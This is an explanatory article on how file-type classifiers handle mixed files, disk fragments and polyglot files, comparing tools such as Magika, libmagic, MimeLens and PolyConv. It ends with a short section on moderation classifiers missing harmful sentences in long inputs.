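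One approach is to divide the file into short pieces and classify each one, but pieces short enough to separate the formats may be too short to classify confidently. Suppose the 2,000 bytes of commands in the 5,000-byte README from earlier are in eight blocks of 250 bytes. No 512-byte piece would contain only commands. If the pieces were 125 bytes, at least one would fall entirely within each block. But that is close to the size, around 100 bytes, at which Magika's confidence drops enough that it starts to return generic labels for some files.

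Overlapping pieces could help locate the boundaries between types, and a rule that neighbouring pieces usually have the same type could remove isolated errors. But neither LABELER nor Magika produces spans, and we can't infer from their whole-file scores how accurately they would identify them.

### Reports from users

Individual reports show which mixtures cause errors, but not how often. No public report of embedded code misleading Magika has been found. In June 2024, users were asking on Google's issue tracker for the tool to support missing file types, such as Mailmap, a format for lists of contributors. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that Magika handles mixed files well, because much of its work is inside Gmail and Drive, where file owners never see the label.

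The file command has a longer public record, and its errors go in both directions. In some cases the embedded part wins:

- The user sascha.zilli, in *Misclassifies html file with embedded Javascript file as 'JavaScript source, ASCII text'*, reported that version 5.45 labelled a file called MailerTest.php as JavaScript. The report describes the file as HTML but gives PHP as the correct answer, so even the person who reported the error used two names for it.
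- On file's bug tracker, another user described malicious web pages that an older version had labelled HTML and a newer one labelled JavaScript. The user conceded that either name was defensible but preferred HTML, because Windows opens the files as HTML and the label decides which malware analyser receives them.
- A set of informal checks on GitHub found seven HTML files in the source code of the Chromium browser that the command labelled JavaScript. Most were partial pages that consisted largely of a script. Four C++ files that contained JavaScript code got the same label.

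The developers responded by changing the order of priority. Each signature has a strength, and when several match, the strongest one determines the result. A patch published by the Linux distribution Debian (2024) cuts the extra strength of several JavaScript signatures from 30 to 20 so that the HTML signatures take priority, because, according to a comment in the patch, web pages typically contain JavaScript.

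That rule makes sense for web pages, but HTML can also be embedded in other files. In December 2024, georgthegreat (2024) reported that version 5.46 labelled a Python test script containing some HTML as an HTML document, which version 5.45 had not done. In April 2025, Albrecht, in *Source code and scripts w/ Doxygen comments classified as HTML*, reported the same label for C files and scripts whose comments contained documentation markup. Albrecht linked this to a similar complaint about version 5.44, so the change in priority can't be the only cause.

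Some README errors don't involve embedded code. In October 2025, the user ea9dtx reported in *plain text file incorrectly detected as ruby script* that the command labelled a Lua library's readme.txt as Ruby. The report doesn't identify the text that triggered the match.

The cause is clearer in a case from January 2026, in which the user ploumfile (2026) reported in *Gemtext file badly recognized as HTML* that the command labelled a document in Gemtext, a simple text format, as HTML. Christos Zoulas, who maintains the command, traced the match to a rule that searches the first 4,096 bytes for the opening of a link tag. The document's only such tag was in a quoted passage about configuring a web server.

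Zoulas told file's mailing list that he could also require a title tag, but that this would break the detection of HTML fragments, adding that "if you try to fix one document, you might break another". He then asked whether a file with the words "hello mom" and one HTML link should count as HTML. A browser would display a working link and a text editor would show the tag, so the answer depends on which program the author had in mind, which the bytes don't record.

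## What happens with compound files and fragments?

A compound file is usually easy to identify when the classifier has the whole file. The list of contents near the end of a .docx file, for example, includes names such as word/document.xml. Ordinary software can then unpack the file and pass each part to a classifier.

Fragments are harder to classify. A fragment is a run of bytes without the rest of its file, such as a disk block or a network packet. Investigators who recover deleted files may have only scattered blocks, with no file names and no record of which blocks belong together. If a block comes from inside an embedded part, a classifier can identify the block's contents correctly but get the file's type wrong.

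### What a block from a PDF contains

*File Fragment Classification* (Roussev and Garfinkel, 2009) surveyed 131,000 PDF files totaling 85 GB and added up the bytes in each kind of content.

| Content | Share of bytes |
|---|---|
| Data compressed with deflate, the usual method in ZIP files | 49.1% |
| JPEG and JPEG 2000 images | 25.4% |
| Black-and-white images in fax-style encodings | 11.2% |
| Bytes specific to PDF | 9.7% |
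| Everything else | 4.6% |

Only about a tenth of the bytes show that the file is a PDF. The rest could just as well come from other formats.

A 4,096-byte block from the middle of a photograph in a PDF contains only JPEG data. Labeling the block "JPEG" is therefore correct, and it helps an investigator choose a tool that might recover the picture. The label is also misleading, because the investigator could conclude that the disk held a separate photograph rather than a document. "PDF" would be the correct label for the file, but nothing in the block shows that it came from a PDF.

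Roussev and Garfinkel therefore proposed asking two questions about each fragment: what is its basic encoding, and does it show any evidence of a compound file? For the photograph, the right answers are "JPEG" and "no evidence".

A PDF fragment contains evidence of its container if it includes the start or end of an embedded object, because PDF marks these with "stream" and "endstream". Roussev and Garfinkel shortened these markers to five characters and still got no false positives on older Word and Excel files. They found no reliable pattern before JPEGs embedded in .doc files.

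Longer fragments are more likely to run past the end of the object they start in. If a fragment of $f$ bytes starts at a random point in an object of $L$ bytes, the chance that it stays inside is about $(L-f)/L$. The average JPEG object in the survey was about 26 KB, so a 512-byte fragment would stay inside 98% of the time and a 4 KB fragment about 85%.

Most tests still label each fragment only with the type of the file it came from. In *SIFT* (2023), a classifier labelled 1,274 of 2,787 PDF fragments as PDF (46%), 1,039 as gzip and 295 as PNG. *SIFT* attributes the gzip and PNG labels to embedded images, but both formats use deflate compression, and deflate data made up half the bytes in Roussev and Garfinkel's PDFs. Many of those 1,334 labels may therefore describe the bytes fairly, even though they were counted as errors. If all of them do, the classifier gave an acceptable answer for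 94% of the fragments. The share of acceptable answers is between 46% and 94%, and finding it would require a label for the contents of each fragment.

Researchers had questioned this kind of test for years. Roussev and Quates (2013) called it "an article of faith" that fragments can be attributed to file types. The earliest fragment classifiers counted how often each byte value occurred. Sceadan, also from 2013, added counts of byte pairs and passed them to a support vector machine, a model that learns boundaries between classes. *FiFTy* (Mittal, Korus and Memon, 2019) replaced the counts with a neural network that learns patterns from raw bytes. On 4,096-byte blocks from 75 file types, FiFTy was 77.5% accurate and Sceadan 69.0%. Mittal, Korus and Memon considered labelling blocks by their contents, but decided that preparing the training data would be too complex.

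### Why compressed and encrypted bytes look alike

Classifiers rely on patterns in data, and both compression and encryption remove them. Any pattern left in a compressed file could have been used to make it smaller, so the output of a good compressor is close to random. Encrypted data should look random to anyone without the key.

The usual measure of randomness is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} f_i \log_2 f_i$$

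Here $f_i$ is the share of bytes with value $i$, and values that don't occur add nothing. Entropy is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021) measured the entropy of 2,048-byte blocks and found that the ranges for ZIP, RAR, JPEG and MP3 all overlapped the range for encrypted data.

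Short blocks make the problem worse. In 512 random bytes, each value should appear twice on average, but by chance some appear five times and others not at all. The measured entropy of such a block averages about 7.6 bits per byte instead of 8. Compressed data differs from random data by much less than that, so chance variation can easily hide the difference.

De Gaspari and colleagues trained a neural network, EnCoD, on the byte counts to distinguish compressed from encrypted data. It was about 82% accurate on 512-byte fragments and 92% accurate on 8 KB fragments. Those figures exclude XZ, a particularly efficient compression format. A version trained only to tell XZ from encrypted data was about 50% accurate on fragments of up to 2 KB, no better than guessing, and about 70% accurate at 8 KB. De Gaspari and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how accurate any classifier can be using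 byte counts alone.

The order of the bytes can help when byte counts don't. JPEG programs add a 00 byte after every FF byte in the image data, apart from a few special markers, so an FF followed by anything other than 00 or one of those markers' codes rules out JPEG image data. Roussev and Garfinkel calculated from their gzip files that this test would rule out JPEG for 83% of 512-byte gzip fragments and 99.97% of 4,096-byte ones. MP3 files also have recognisable headers at predictable intervals.

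Deflate has no such markers. It gives common symbols short codes and stores the table of codes at the start of each compressed section, so a fragment from the middle usually lacks the table. Roussev and Garfinkel tried to decode 4,096-byte pieces of gzip files with tables from other files. The decoder reported an error only once, although the wrong table should produce nonsense. Trial decoding therefore doesn't help to recognise deflate data either.

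Even a classifier that recognises the encoding may be unable to tell which type of file it came from. Suppose a disk has 1,000 blocks of JPEG data, 700 from JPEG files and 300 from PDFs, with nothing to distinguish them. A classifier that always answers "JPEG" scores 70% when the correct label is the type of the file. No amount of training can improve on that. For a block $x$ and a file type $t$, the highest possible accuracy is

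$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_t P(t \mid x)$$

The best strategy is to name the file type that most often contains such a block. In practice, pictures inside PDFs may have slightly different compression settings from separate JPEGs, which would raise the limit a little.

### How MimeLens classifies a fragment

MimeLens is Bommarito's family of classifiers for fragments from any position in a file. It works in three stages:

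1. An encoder, a neural network that turns bytes into vectors, learns from windows taken at random positions in 33 GB of mostly binary files. The training process hides 30% of each window and the encoder learns to predict the missing pieces. This stage needs no type labels.
2. The encoder converts each piece of a new window into a vector of 512 numbers. The program averages these vectors to get one vector for the whole window.
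3. A linear classifier, trained on labelled files while the encoder stays fixed, uses that vector to choose one of 125 MIME types.

The versions differ in how they divide the bytes. The byte version treats each byte as a separate piece and reads at most 1,022 bytes. The 16K and 64K versions, named after their vocabulary sizes, combine common byte sequences into longer pieces. On average, the 16K version reads about 1,765 bytes of a 4,096-byte block, and the 64K version reads about 2,134.

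Averaging can weaken a short but important clue. MimeLens averages all positions in the window equally, whereas Magika keeps the highest value of each learned pattern, wherever it occurs. According to the Hugging Face documentation page for one of MimeLens's byte versions, *mimelens-001-medium-byte-s2*, PNG and ZIP files are easier to identify from their first 256 bytes to 1 KB than from 4 KB, because a long compressed body dilutes the header's signal.

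Bommarito compared MimeLens with Magika 1.1 and libmagic in three situations, using a different version of MimeLens for each.

| Input | MimeLens version | MimeLens | Magika | libmagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete files | 16K | 82.9% | 72.2% | supplied the true labels |
| First network packet | byte | 85.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Disk blocks from mid-file | 64K | 26.6% | 11.2% | 9.3% |

### Complete files and first packets

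The first comparison used 1,024 files and treated libmagic's answers as correct. Magika uses different names for some types, so its exact-match score was only 65.3%, against 82.8% for MimeLens. Bommarito then made a table of 21 equivalent labels, which raised Magika's score to 72.2%. He based the table on Magika's most common mismatches in the same collection of files, so the adjusted gap may not hold elsewhere.

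Magika scored 0% on 90 C++ files even though it has a label for C++, so some naming differences probably remain. MimeLens recognised only 22% of GIF images, 18% of PHP files and 15% of Perl files, while Magika got all of them right. GIFs start with magic bytes that identify the format, so MimeLens failed to make good use of evidence that was in the files.

The choice of true labels matters even more for mixed files. Users have reported that libmagic labelled Python scripts and C files as HTML because of markup inside them. If this collection contained one of those Python scripts, learning the mistake would raise MimeLens's score, and Magika's answer of "Python" would be marked wrong.

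For the packet test, Bommarito sent 500 files from a computer to itself and captured 498 of them cleanly. Each packet carried up to 1,448 bytes of a file. Every one-packet test used the first packet, which contained the file's header, although the abstract describes the packet as "mid-stream". The result therefore shows that MimeLens can identify a file from its opening bytes, but not that it can do so from an arbitrary packet.

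A separate test shows how much the header matters. When Bommarito replaced the first 64 bytes of each file with zeros, the accuracy of a shorter-window byte version fell from 81.7% to 52.0%. When he put 8 KB of unrelated bytes before each file, it fell to about 3%. That version reads only the first 254 bytes of its input, so it read none of the original file. The second test resembles an extreme kind of mixed file, and it counts a correct identification of the bytes at the front as an error.

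The packet test also put Magika at a disadvantage, but this explains little of the gap. Bommarito filled the rest of a 4,096-byte buffer with zeros, so the window that Magika reads at the end contained no file data. Magika still scored only 61.8% with three packets, which are enough to fill the buffer for larger files. Even libmagic, whose own output supplied the true labels, scored only 79.1% with the first 4,096 bytes.

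### Blocks from the middle of files

The disk test is the closest to the PDF example. Bommarito put 3,066 files of 99 types on a 1 GB disk image and drew 1,000 random blocks of 4,096 bytes. Of these, 980 came from beyond the first block of a file. He used a forensic tool to find which file each block belonged to and took that file's libmagic label as the correct answer. He also removed every file on the disk from the linear classifier's training data.

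The 64K version's 26.6% has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 32%, which reflects the small number of files (254) that the blocks came from. The other two versions scored about 22%. In repeated tests with different disk layouts and file systems, the byte version stayed between 18% and 23%, while libmagic and Magika stayed between 9% and 15%. MimeLens's lead therefore looks reliable, even though it misidentified most blocks.

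Accuracy differs sharply between text and compressed data, which the average does not show. The next table gives the byte version's accuracy by type, alongside FiFTy's results from its own test. The two tests used different collections, so small gaps between their results mean little.

| Type | MimeLens, byte version | Magika | libmagic | FiFTy, 512 bytes | FiFTy, 4,096 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
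| SVG | 98% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| CSV | 88% | 100% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Plain text | 84% | 38% | 96% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| gzip | 20% | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 42.1% |
| PNG | 5% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| JPEG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| FLAC audio | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74.2% | 97.9% |
| ZIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
| 7z | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

SVG images are text files full of distinctive tags, so almost any block is enough to identify them. But the 98% figure comes from 53 blocks in a handful of files, and could change a good deal with other files.

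Bommarito argues that no classifier can identify blocks from the middle of compressed and encrypted files. FiFTy's results support this for 7z and partly for ZIP, but not for PNG, JPEG or FLAC. FiFTy did far better on those three types with 512 bytes of input than MimeLens did with 1,022, so a smaller input window doesn't explain MimeLens's failures.

FiFTy had an easier test because Mittal and colleagues trained it on labelled blocks from the same collection they tested it on. They also shuffled the blocks before dividing them, so the training and test sets may have included blocks from the same file. On a separate collection of US government documents, accuracy across all types fell to 55.9%, and FiFTy often confused JPEG with PDF, PowerPoint and Word files that contained JPEGs. But the rule about FF bytes is part of the JPEG format, so a classifier must be able to score above 0% on JPEG.

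The linear classifier is a more likely cause. Bommarito's description suggests that the classifier learned the labels from the openings of files. If so, its training data had no examples from the middle of a JPEG labelled as JPEG. He expects that further training of the whole model could change the results.

Some of MimeLens's other errors may come from the labels. The test labels a block from a PNG image inside a Word document as "Word", so a classifier that answers "PNG" is marked wrong. The per-type scores don't show how often this happened.

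Encrypted data raises a similar problem. Bommarito gave the byte version of MimeLens 1,000 blocks from an encrypted disk, and it labelled 99.3% of them application/octet-stream, the MIME type for unidentified binary data. That is a sensible answer, but the main test would have counted it as an error for files labelled application/encrypted, which may explain why MimeLens scored 0% on blocks from those files.

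The overall score also depends on the mix of files. Bommarito limited each type to 5% of the disk's bytes because one 700 MB ZIP file had taken up 88% of an earlier image. His collection has more compressed and encrypted files than a typical disk, so MimeLens would score higher on a disk full of source code and lower on one full of films.

He recommends labelling blocks that look compressed or encrypted as "opaque" and applying a confidence threshold to the rest. In his tests, rejecting the least confident 20% of answers raised accuracy on the others by 5 to 10 points. Roussev and Garfinkel likewise considered a method that gets 60% of fragments right and leaves 40% unlabelled more useful than one that gets 80% right and 20% wrong, because an investigator can rely on every label the first method gives.

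A classifier that accepts bytes from any position could also scan a whole mixed file window by window and list what it finds. The 16K version would need about 57 windows for a 100,000-byte file. Bommarito measured 202 milliseconds per window on a desktop processor, so the scan would take about 12 seconds, or about half a second on a graphics card. He scored each window against the type of the whole file, so his tests don't show how accurate such a list would be.

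## Can polyglot files be detected reliably?

A neural network trained on polyglots can detect nearly all the polyglots in a test set built the same way as its training set. Nobody has shown that it would be reliable on everyday files, where polyglots are so rare that even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. For images, a simpler defence is to rebuild every file without its extra content, which makes detection unnecessary.

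### How scanners miss the second format

Malware scanners usually choose their checks by format, so a scanner that stops at the first format it recognizes never checks a polyglot's second format. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier tests of this weakness. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov found that 20 of 36 malware detectors misclassified a malicious polyglot made from two archive formats. In 2020, Bridges and colleagues found that four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java archives. Koch and colleagues suspect that the products treated these files as harmless images, but they can't prove it.

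Checking every file against every format would catch more polyglot files, but Jana and Shmatikov argued that it would be too slow. Attackers use polyglot files in practice. Koch and colleagues found 30 malicious samples and 15 attacks in public reports, and Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026) describes such files as increasingly common.

*How to better identify (weaponized) file formats* (Lagadec, 2025) uses known samples to show that general file-type classifiers have the same limitation. One sample starts like a PDF but opens in Word, and libmagic labels it a PDF. For files that are both a Windows installer and a Java archive, libmagic reports the installer, while Magika sometimes reports one format and sometimes the other, so each label is correct but incomplete.

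In *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files* (2022), Koch, Oesch and colleagues trained models to detect polyglots. They used a public tool to combine harmless files in 21 pairs of formats, and tested the models on 6,303 polyglots and 7,799 ordinary files. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Polyglots found | False alarms on ordinary files | F1 |
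|---|---|---|---|
| file, set to report further matches | 28.1% | 0.09% | 43.9% |
| MalConv2, a neural network that reads raw bytes | 95.2% | 2.9% | 95.8% |
| CatBoost, decision trees that use byte counts and file's answer | 95.5% | 2.7% | 96.0% |

The file command found all 463 polyglots in which the two formats were interleaved, but only about 66 of the 2,574 in which one file followed the other. The trained models found far more polyglots overall but raised about thirty times as many false alarms.

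### PolyConv and its dataset

For the 2024 study, Koch and colleagues built a much larger dataset and adapted a neural network to it. They collected ordinary files in 13 formats from GitHub, including images, archives, scripts and Windows programs. They removed suspicious files, files whose extension didn't match the contents and files that suitable software couldn't open, although they were more lenient with loosely defined script formats. They then used a program to combine pairs of harmless donor files, imitating the arrangements in the malicious samples. The team kept these donor files separate from the ordinary files in the dataset, and the resulting polyglots cover 32 combinations of formats.

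| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | 25,192 | 9,975 |
| Polyglots | 1,148,604 | 213,109 |

Because all the donors are harmless, a model has to recognise that a file combines two formats to do well on this dataset, and recognising malware doesn't help. But every reported score comes from these generated files, and none comes from the 30 real samples.

The network, PolyConv, works in four steps:

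1. It converts each raw byte into a vector of learned values.
2. It compares short windows of the file with 512 learned patterns. Each window is 16 bytes long, and a new one starts every 8 bytes.
3. Global max pooling, which Magika also uses, keeps the strongest response to each pattern.
4. Three further layers combine these 512 values, and a final layer gives the answer.

The short windows are the main change from MalConv, the malware detector that PolyConv is based on. MalConv uses windows of 512 bytes that don't overlap, so a script of 100 bytes would fill at most a fifth of one. The same script would completely fill 10 or 11 of PolyConv's windows. Max pooling suits this task better than it suits Magika's, because a tiny script makes a file a polyglot just as a long one does, so the share of the file in each format doesn't matter.

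Koch and colleagues trained two versions of their model that differ only in the final layer. The binary version labels each file as polyglot or ordinary, which is enough for a website that rejects suspicious uploads. The multi-label version lists every format it detects, so a security system can run the checks for each one.

| Question | PolyConv, F1 | Best existing tool, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file a polyglot? | 99.20% | 93.32% (PolyFile) |
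| Which formats does it contain? | 99.47% | 83.74% (polydet) |

The other tools compared were file, TrID and binwalk, which searches for files embedded in other files. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives the same scores for PolyConv.

Part of the gap in the second row comes from scripts. PolyFile, polydet and file all rely on libmagic's rules, which label PowerShell and JavaScript as plain text, and the test counts that as an error. Koch and colleagues defend this scoring because a working script is much more dangerous than a text log. But a tool could detect that an image also contains text and still be marked wrong because it didn't name the language. Lagadec, who works on malware detection, considers misidentified scripts a much more common problem than polyglots.

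PolyConv's performance probably owes more to its training data than to its architecture. MalConv, trained on the same files, performed almost as well. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, was 0.99989, compared with 0.99998 for PolyConv.

### What does an F1 score of 99.20% mean here?

Polyglots make up 95.5% of the test set. Suppose a program answers "polyglot" every time without reading the file. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 95.5%, so

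$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.955 \times 1}{0.955 + 1} \approx 97.7\%$$

That would put PolyConv only 1.5 points above a program that does nothing, and PolyFile more than four points below it.

The calculation assumes that polyglots are the positive class, the one whose precision and recall go into the score. The text of the study doesn't state this directly. The score could also be an average over both classes, weighted by their size, or it could treat ordinary files as the positive class. The choice makes a large difference to what 99.20% would mean:

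| How F1 was calculated | Score for always answering "polyglot" | False-alarm rates that fit 99.20% |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglots as the positive class | 97.7% | 0 to 34% |
| Both classes, weighted by size | 93.3% | 0 to 17% |
| Ordinary files as the positive class | 0% | 0 to 1.6% |

The first row is the most likely reading. Koch and colleagues describe recall as the ability to detect polyglots, and the 2022 study explicitly made polyglots the positive class. They also attribute the existing tools' low scores to false negatives, which makes sense if the tools were missing polyglots. But one sentence attributes `file`'s low recall to extra formats that the tool reported for ordinary files. If polyglots were the positive class, those errors would lower precision and leave recall unchanged. The weighted average would explain that sentence, but on that reading the constant answer still scores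 as well as PolyFile.

So the F1 score is poor evidence about false alarms. If PolyConv found every polyglot but flagged a third of the ordinary files, it would still score about 99.2% on this test. On a test with equal numbers of polyglots and ordinary files, the same detector would score about 85%.

The area under the precision-recall curve gives a tighter limit. A detector that ranked files at random would get about 0.955 on this test set, and PolyConv's 0.99998 leaves almost no room for ordinary files to rank above polyglots. Let $F$ be the false-alarm rate at the threshold where PolyConv finds 99% of polyglots. There are 0.0468 ordinary files per polyglot in the test, so over the last 1% of recall the curve must lose an area of at least

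$$0.01 \times \frac{0.0468F}{1 + 0.0468F}$$

The whole curve loses only about 0.00002, so $F$ can't be much more than 5%, even allowing for rounding, and the true rate could be far lower. PolyConv therefore separates these two groups of files well, again assuming that polyglots are the positive class.

### False alarms when polyglots are rare

A mail service sees the opposite mix of files. Assume that one file in 100,000 is a polyglot, which is a guess for illustration, and that a detector has 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 10 million files there are 100 polyglots, of which the detector finds 99. It also flags about 10,000 ordinary files. Its precision is

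$$\frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

About 99 of every 100 reports would be wrong. The result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million files | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.03% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

The test set is too small to show which row applies to PolyConv. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ ordinary files, we can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. For 9,975 files that is 0.03%, so even if PolyConv raised no false alarms in the test, 97% of its reports could be wrong in everyday use. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, a test would need about 300,000 ordinary files with no false alarms. Those files would also have to resemble the ones the service receives, and a sample from GitHub may not.

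The same arithmetic changes the ranking in the 2022 study. At one polyglot per 100,000 files, about one in 3,000 of MalConv2's reports would be correct, and about one in 320 of the file command's. The command's F1 score is less than half of MalConv2's, but its reports would be roughly ten times as likely to be correct. It would also miss most of the polyglots, so neither tool is good enough to block files automatically.

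Low precision matters less if a report only triggers another check. Sending 10,000 of 10 million files to a second scanner adds little work, and the files' owners needn't notice. The multi-label version of PolyConv suits this purpose because its labels can also be used to choose the scanner. Blocking the 10,000 files would be much worse, since nearly all would be legitimate.

### Legitimate files with a second format inside

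Koch and colleagues noticed that `file` reported several formats for some ordinary Windows programs, web applications, PHP scripts and BMP images. They think embedded resources may have caused the errors on the Windows programs. Such programs often contain icons, pictures and other files that they need to run.

A polyglot file is valid in more than one format, so software for each format can open it. A program with a PNG icon inside it is different, because the file doesn't start with PNG's magic bytes and an image viewer can't open it. Finding a second format's signature in the middle of a file is therefore not enough to identify a polyglot. A detector has to work out whether some program would accept the whole file as that second format.

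Polyglot files are hard to detect from the formats' official rules because many programs also open files that break those rules. PHP, for example, skips bytes it can't parse until it reaches valid code. PolyConv's max pooling discards the position of each pattern, so its later layers have no direct record of whether PNG data was at the start of the file or among a program's resources. Those layers can still learn which formats normally occur together, but only with enough examples of legitimate embedding. The training set averages about 1,900 ordinary files per format, which is not many for a format as varied as Windows programs.

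The rate of errors caused by legitimate embedding also depends on the sample. In the 2022 test, the `file` tool raised only about seven false alarms on 7,799 ordinary files, about 780 of which were Windows programs.

Some true polyglots are harmless too. Some medical images are valid as both DICOM and TIFF, and Koch and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they still had to find a way to handle them. A self-extracting archive runs as a Windows program, but an unzipping program can also open it. A detector would be right to label it a polyglot, but a mail filter that treated the label as proof of malware would be wrong. PolyConv can't tell harmless polyglots from malicious ones because all the polyglots in its training data were harmless. It can show that a file needs more checks, but other software has to decide whether the contents are dangerous.

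### New formats, large files and unfamiliar positions

Koch and colleagues don't claim that PolyConv works on formats outside its training data. The most important omission from that data is modern Microsoft Office files, which are often used to deliver malware. These are compound files, so even ordinary ones would look like a mixture of formats. Koch and colleagues also think PolyConv would need training on as wide a range of formats as the file command supports before people would widely adopt it.

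File size also limits detection. PolyConv reads more of a file than Magika does, but it still has a maximum input size and can't detect anything beyond it. The team tried reading the start and end of each file instead, which didn't improve the results. This was a weak test, though, because PolyConv could already read nearly all the files in the dataset in full. The team wants a better way to choose which parts of a large file to read, but leaves that to future work.

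PolyConv may also miss a second format in a part of the file where the training polyglots never had one. Max pooling should help, because it counts a pattern equally wherever it appears. But windows start only every 8 bytes, so if an embedded part moves by 3 bytes, the windows divide it differently and the learned patterns may match it more weakly. Koch and colleagues haven't tested PolyConv on new positions, and no later independent test of it has turned up.

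### Hand-written rules and structural parsing

Koch and colleagues also wrote rules to find extra content in image files, using YARA, a language for describing patterns in suspicious files. The rules found 82.08% of the polyglots, with an F1 score of 90.15%. Together these imply a precision above 99.9%, so almost all the errors were missed polyglots. The team considered this detection rate too low except for systems that must process files very quickly. The rules worked poorly for flexible formats such as PowerShell and JavaScript, which have no required signature, and each new combination of formats needed new rules.

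The rules' high precision may make them more useful than their F1 score indicates, because false alarms matter a lot when polyglots are rare. But precision could be high despite a significant false-alarm rate if the test set consisted mostly of polyglots.

PolyFile goes further than a list of signatures. The security company Trail of Bits developed it to map the structure of unusual files, including polyglots. Trail of Bits' *libmagic* (2022) explains that the company rewrote libmagic's matching program in Python because the original would miss many such files and made it difficult to trace a match back to its position. PolyFile differs from the ordinary file command in three ways:

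- By default, it reports every format that matches.
- It searches for files inside other files, including the contents of ZIP archives.
- For some formats, including PDF, ZIP and JPEG, it parses the file and records what each part is for.

Its F1 score of 93.32% on the binary question means that it found at least 87% of the polyglots, because a lower recall would give a lower F1 score even with perfect precision. Koch and colleagues recommend it as a filter until a version of PolyConv that covers many more formats is available.

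A list of matches still needs interpretation. In the project's documentation, *PolyFile* identifies one example file as a PNG image, a PDF, a ZIP archive, a Java archive and a program in Brainf***, a joke programming language. The ZIP and Java labels describe the same content, because a Java archive is a kind of ZIP file. The joke language has only eight commands, all punctuation marks, and ignores every other character, so many files are technically valid programs in it. An administrator would have to decide which pairs of labels deserve attention. The results also depend on the quality of the signatures. PolyFile originally used TrID's simpler ones, but its developers replaced them because they were slow and produced too many false positives.

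A parser could also check files that a faster detector has flagged. *Rhea* (2026) applies this idea to ransomware, which encrypts its victims' files. It first flags data that looks encrypted, then uses format-specific parsers to check whether the data is a compressed image, a font or some other legitimate part of the file. A similar check could recognise that the PNG in a Windows program is one of its icons. *Rhea* doesn't test polyglots, so there is no figure for how many false alarms such a check would remove.

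Lagadec suggests also using the file's extension as evidence, because Windows, macOS and Linux normally use it to choose which program opens the file. His experimental tool, ftguess, starts with the formats that the extension allows and checks whether the contents match one of them. If a file is valid as both PDF and Word and its name ends in .doc, the tool would check Word first. This helps to choose the right scanner for the format that a double-click would open, but it doesn't reveal the second format. The method also fails if someone renames the file or if another program opens it regardless of its name. Lagadec has yet to test it on a large dataset.

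### Rebuilding images without the extra content

Since image formats are relatively simple, software can remove a second format from an image file without detecting it first. Koch and colleagues built ImSan, a tool that opens an image with Pillow, a Python image library, and saves the picture as a new file without its metadata. The new file omits anything that came before the picture, after it or in its comments. ImSan works on any format that Pillow can both read and write, such as JPEG, PNG, GIF and TIFF.

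The team ran ImSan on 392 image polyglots chosen at random from their dataset, inspected the new files by hand, and found that none contained the second format. With this sample size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. But the method has a strong advantage over detection because a service can rebuild every image it receives, so it doesn't matter how rare polyglots are, and there are no false alarms to investigate.

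Rebuilding an ordinary photograph removes its date and camera settings, along with the video or other data that some phones store after the picture. Saving a JPEG again can also slightly reduce its quality. These losses may be acceptable for profile pictures but not for medical images or court evidence. Pillow may also have security flaws that a malicious image could exploit, so Koch and colleagues advise running ImSan in an isolated environment.

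ImSan isn't designed to remove data hidden in a picture's colours. A scanner wouldn't normally recognise such data as a second file format, but another program could extract it. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025) describes Open Image Content Disarm and Reconstruction, a tool for JPEGs that removes extra structures and metadata and alters the pixels to disrupt hidden data.

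Security companies also recommend rebuilding other kinds of file. Kaspersky advises it for email attachments, and Glasswall's *Polyglot files* treats detection as a secondary goal because detection projects have had mixed results. Both companies sell products that rebuild files, so their advice isn't independent. Koch and colleagues didn't test any commercial product, and ImSan's result can't be extended to formats such as PDF, where the owner may want to keep scripts and attachments. Koch and colleagues recommend rebuilding files wherever software can do it reliably and using a trained detector for formats too complex to rebuild.

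## Do moderation and safety classifiers have the same problem?

Moderation and safety classifiers partly share this problem. Like file-type classifiers, they usually give one label to a whole input, overlook small parts of long inputs and miss anything outside their input window. But they judge what content means, for instance whether a post is hateful or whether a web page contains instructions aimed at an AI system.

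Moderation differs from identifying file formats in two ways. A single threat can make a long message unacceptable, whereas a README with one line of shell commands is still Markdown. The correct moderation label can also depend on how the parts relate. Two harmless parts can be harmful together, and a document may quote harmful text to criticise it.

### Harmful sentences in long inputs

Nobody appears to have run a graded test on mixed files, but there is one for harmful text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences from labelled collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments, then asked three language models to list the harmful ones. They varied the input length from 600 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the harmful share from 5% to 50%, and repeated every setting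 128 times.

When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models' recall and precision both fell. In 1,500-token inputs, Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. The models received each input in full, so the input window didn't cause these problems.

Classifying one sentence at a time avoids this dilution but can cause many false alarms. In a collection where 11% of comments were toxic, Llama 3 found 98% of the toxic ones this way, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. In the longer inputs, it flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones.

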